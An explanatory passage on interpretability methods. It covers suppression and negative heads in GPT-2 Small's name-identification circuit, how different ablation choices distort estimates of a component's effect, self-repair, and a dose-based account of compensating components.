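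The S-Inhibition heads suppress attention. They add a signal to the Name Movers' queries that lowers attention to "John". When Wang and colleagues patched this route, the Name Movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The signal has two parts, one for the repeated name itself and one for the position where it first occurred. By patching in signals from altered sentences, they found that the two parts nearly add up:

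$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal $s_{\text{tok}}$ takes the same values, or 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary". Ablating the S-Inhibition heads lowers the logit difference, so a ranking based on ablation would list them as supporting the correct answer, although they work entirely by suppressing attention to the wrong one.

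Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct answer. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues call these heads Negative Name Movers. Like the Name Movers, they attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction.

A circuit without negative heads can still look accurate. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no negative heads and no backup heads, which normally contribute little to the task. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the more complete circuit's was off by 0.46. The omission became clear only when they removed the same heads from the simpler circuit and the full model, and the full model did much better.

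### Why head 10.7 opposes a correct answer

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 performs copy suppression by attending back to the first "love" and lowering that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

It also explains why the head lowers the logit of the correct answer in the name task. That answer, "Mary", is already in the text, so the head lowers its logit for the same reason that it lowers the logit of "love". The head reduces the model's loss on ordinary text, so it looks harmful only because of the task.

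The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, predicting the token draws the head's attention to that token more than to any other.

McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of the head's behavior this mechanism covers. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They replaced everything else with average values and compared the result with replacing the head's whole direct output by its average:

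$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Both quantities are average KL divergences from the full model's output. The figure therefore depends on using averages as the replacement, and its reference point is the model's current predictions. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

Linearized attribution correctly gives a head like this a negative score, because the head adds directly to a logit with no threshold in between. However, McDougall and colleagues warn that some attribution methods identify only components that help complete a task, so they miss suppressors.

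### What to put in place of a head

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model's predictions. It deletes the information the component carried about the current input, and only this effect shows what the component contributed. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or later layers may enter unfamiliar states.

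To limit spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The constant $a$ is found by gradient descent, starting from the component's average. No replacement chosen independently of the current input can have a smaller average effect than this constant.

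They compared six replacements for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on the name task:

| Method | Replacement value | Median effect, relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | value on a random prompt from the task | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | average over prompts with altered names | 3.2 | 0.833 |
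| Mean | average over the task's prompts | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | value on the same prompt with other names | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal | best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the effect of zero ablation is therefore spoofing. Counterfactual ablation, here meaning substituting a value from an altered prompt, comes close to optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues used the counterfactual mean in their circuit because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three different names because an average over ordinary task sentences would still contain the information that a name occurs twice.

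The table gives unsigned measures of how far the predictions move from the full model's, so a Name Mover and a negative head can both score high. Identifying a suppressor requires checking whether the correct answer's logit rises or falls.

A smaller effect estimate is also not always more accurate. Suppose a neuron lowers a token's logit by 2 on every prompt in a task. Mean ablation and optimal ablation both restore the same suppression, so the neuron scores zero, while zero ablation would reveal the effect.

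Whether ablating a head raises or lowers the correct answer's logit can depend on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head lowers that logit by 1 on the current prompt, by 2 on average, and by 3 on some other prompt. Zero ablation raises the logit by 1, so the head looks like a suppressor. Mean ablation lowers the logit by 1, and substituting the head's output from the other prompt lowers it by 2, so the head seems to support the answer. These results are consistent because the head suppresses the answer on this prompt, but less than it usually does.

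Normalization can also reverse the sign. Before the unembedding, most transformers divide the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division then enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

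$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S'$ is the factor after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount it adds directly to the logit.

If a head contributes 0.5 of a token's logit of 15, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.04, the logit changes by 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08. The head supports the token, but ablation makes it look like a weak suppressor. Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could have caused them.

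For a suppressor, the distortion can make the head's effect look larger or smaller than it is. If the head lowers the logit by 0.5 and the ratio is again 1.04, removing it raises the logit by 1.12, more than twice its direct effect. But a suppressor may have been canceling part of the stream, so that removing it makes the stream longer. With a ratio of 0.97, the logit rises by only 0.035, which almost completely hides the suppression. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio on tokens that a head strongly supported, so their data don't show which case is more common for suppressors. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

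Another precaution is to test heads both by setting their outputs to zero and by replacing them with outputs from a contrasting condition. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how this changed Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. They scored sets of heads by how much of this change disappeared after zeroing, and by how well substituting average outputs from the opposite condition reproduced it. Zeroing may remove an effect only because it disrupts the model, but disruption is less likely to explain a shift of the right size toward the opposite condition.

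### Self-repair

Ablating a head can greatly understate its effect because later components compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the correct name and the two negative heads suppressed it less. One of the negative heads, 10.7, began to promote it. Unlike the compensation inside a single softmax, this self-repair involves later components.

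Rushing and Nanda measure it as the part of the change in the logit that the ablated head's direct effect doesn't explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation alone would make the head seem less than half as important as its direct effect suggests.

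Suppression is one cause of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the name task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the Name Movers are removed.

The backup heads produce the same result in a different way:

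| Type of head | While the Name Movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name | After the Name Movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to it more | lowers its logit | lowers the logit less |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit | raises the logit more |

Ablation can also underestimate a suppressor's effect. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a predicted token, which leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. Removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more strongly, which partly offsets the removal. Removing a head that lowers a logit by 0.5 might then raise the logit by only 0.2. This resembles the case of two inhibitory weights that can each silence a feature, except that 11.10 suppresses more strongly when 10.7 is gone.

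Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text, in some cases across a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

They identified two mechanisms. Changes in normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they describe as a rough indication. A few neurons that had been opposing the head also opposed it less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for 10% of the direct effect of the head they tested. But the neurons involved varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

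Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". They also speculated that each layer refines the model's current prediction, so a later head may make refinements that an ablated head would have made.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to react to an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal. Ordinary ablation tries only one replacement value, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that was responding to it all along. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps.

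In one study, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. The outcome measure was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words ("true" or "false" in various spellings) minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, swapping the activations of a "core" of one or two neurons between partner prompts cut the model's total effect on the verdict by 53% to 57%.

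For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on a prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its original value, at $\lambda = 0$ it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about the verdict, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value. Solving for $\lambda$ shows that any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose:

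$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner, and compare this with a pair whose activations are 2.1 and 1.9:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement (3 vs. 1) | Dose on its false partner | Dose on the true statement (2.1 vs. 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 | −20 |
| 2.4 (average over a dataset) | +0.4 | −0.4 | +4 |

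In the pair with the larger difference, zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, so it removes the signal in neither case. Mean ablation comes closer to removing it, but its dose can be large when the two activations are similar, and it reached 5.1 in absolute value in the experiments. Resampling from other prompts in the task gives doses near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other statement is true or false.

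Ahmad and colleagues measured the effect on later neurons and other single directions in the model's weights with a nested intervention:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose and record the verdict margin.
2. Apply the same dose rule to the partner prompt and record the later direction's activation there.
3. Return to the first prompt, keep the core at its dose, and replace the direction's activation with the recorded one.
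4. Subtract the new margin from the one in step 1.

The result, $E$, is the direction's contribution to the verdict at that dose. A positive $E$ means the direction supports the correct verdict. The core has the same dose in both margins, so its direct contribution cancels out.

Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

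The intercept, "own", is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and the slope $\gamma$ measures how the direction responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted values on true statements are −0.33 for "own" and −0.73 for $\gamma$:

| Dose | State of the core | Neuron's contribution to the margin |
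|---|---|---|
| +1 | unchanged | −1.06 |
| 0 | no verdict signal | −0.33 |
| −1 | partner's signal | +0.40 |

The neuron suppresses the correct verdict before any intervention. Removing the core's signal eliminates 0.73 of this suppression, and an ordinary ablation study would count that change as self-repair.

The core could make $\gamma$ negative by exciting a neuron that suppresses the answer or by inhibiting one that supports it, so a counterweight isn't necessarily an inhibitory weight.

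### How well the line fits

Of the 81 later directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. To check separately whether the response is linear, they fitted lines to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The held-out $R^2$ was 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

These doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might predict them well. A simple interpolation between neighboring measurements had about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth. The responses are therefore curved, though adding a quadratic term barely changed the slopes. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, the responses level off and the line no longer applies.

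The model's weights partly predict the size of the slopes. Directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have larger slopes in absolute value, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 within each model. The alignment measure is similar to the size of a virtual weight. It doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, so finding a slope's sign still requires an intervention.

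Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small, using Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

The other negative head, 11.10, was an exception, as its contribution first fell and then rose as the dose changed. Much of the core's influence on 11.10 passes through 10.7, which was also changing. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and almost four times as steep.

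The result for GPT-2 Small depends somewhat on the measurement at $\lambda = 1$. Without it, two of the later heads no longer have a reliable slope, and one earlier head, which the core can't influence, appears to have one.

### One mechanism or several

The results support part of the claim. Some components that seem to compensate for an ablation do oppose the ablated component in the intact model, and they respond gradually. McDougall and colleagues had already shown this for head 10.7, and the dose experiments also show it in many neurons in larger models.

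But heads with a shared slope can work through different mechanisms. Five of the seven heads that follow the law in GPT-2 Small are backup heads. According to McDougall and colleagues, backup heads raise a name's logit when they attend to it, while head 10.7 lowers it. Both have negative slopes because both change in ways that help the correct name when the Name Movers weaken, and the law describes only this combined result.

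A straight line also doesn't rule out switching. Each measurement is an average over several hundred prompt pairs. If a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose in each pair, the average could still change smoothly. Responses on individual prompts would be a better test. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't exclude components that become active only after an ablation.

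The two studies also report different figures for normalization, but the figures measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, while Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of a whole head with an unrelated one, which usually shortened the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues gave one or two neurons the values those neurons have on a nearly identical prompt, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

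The dose account could explain some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda observed, because each random replacement produces a different dose. This explanation is untested on ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural partner and so the dose is undefined.

The main experiments cover one task, measure the verdict at one answer position, and use only statement pairs that the model judged correctly. Ahmad and colleagues selected only directions that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other neurons. The selection would also miss a neuron that suppresses the answer only through later features and whose own strongest effects on the output include no such words.

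The law also poorly describes a single JumpReLU feature that the core silences. As the core's signal weakens, the feature's output stays at zero and then jumps, so a slope measured near $\lambda = 1$ would be zero, like the linearized attribution score.
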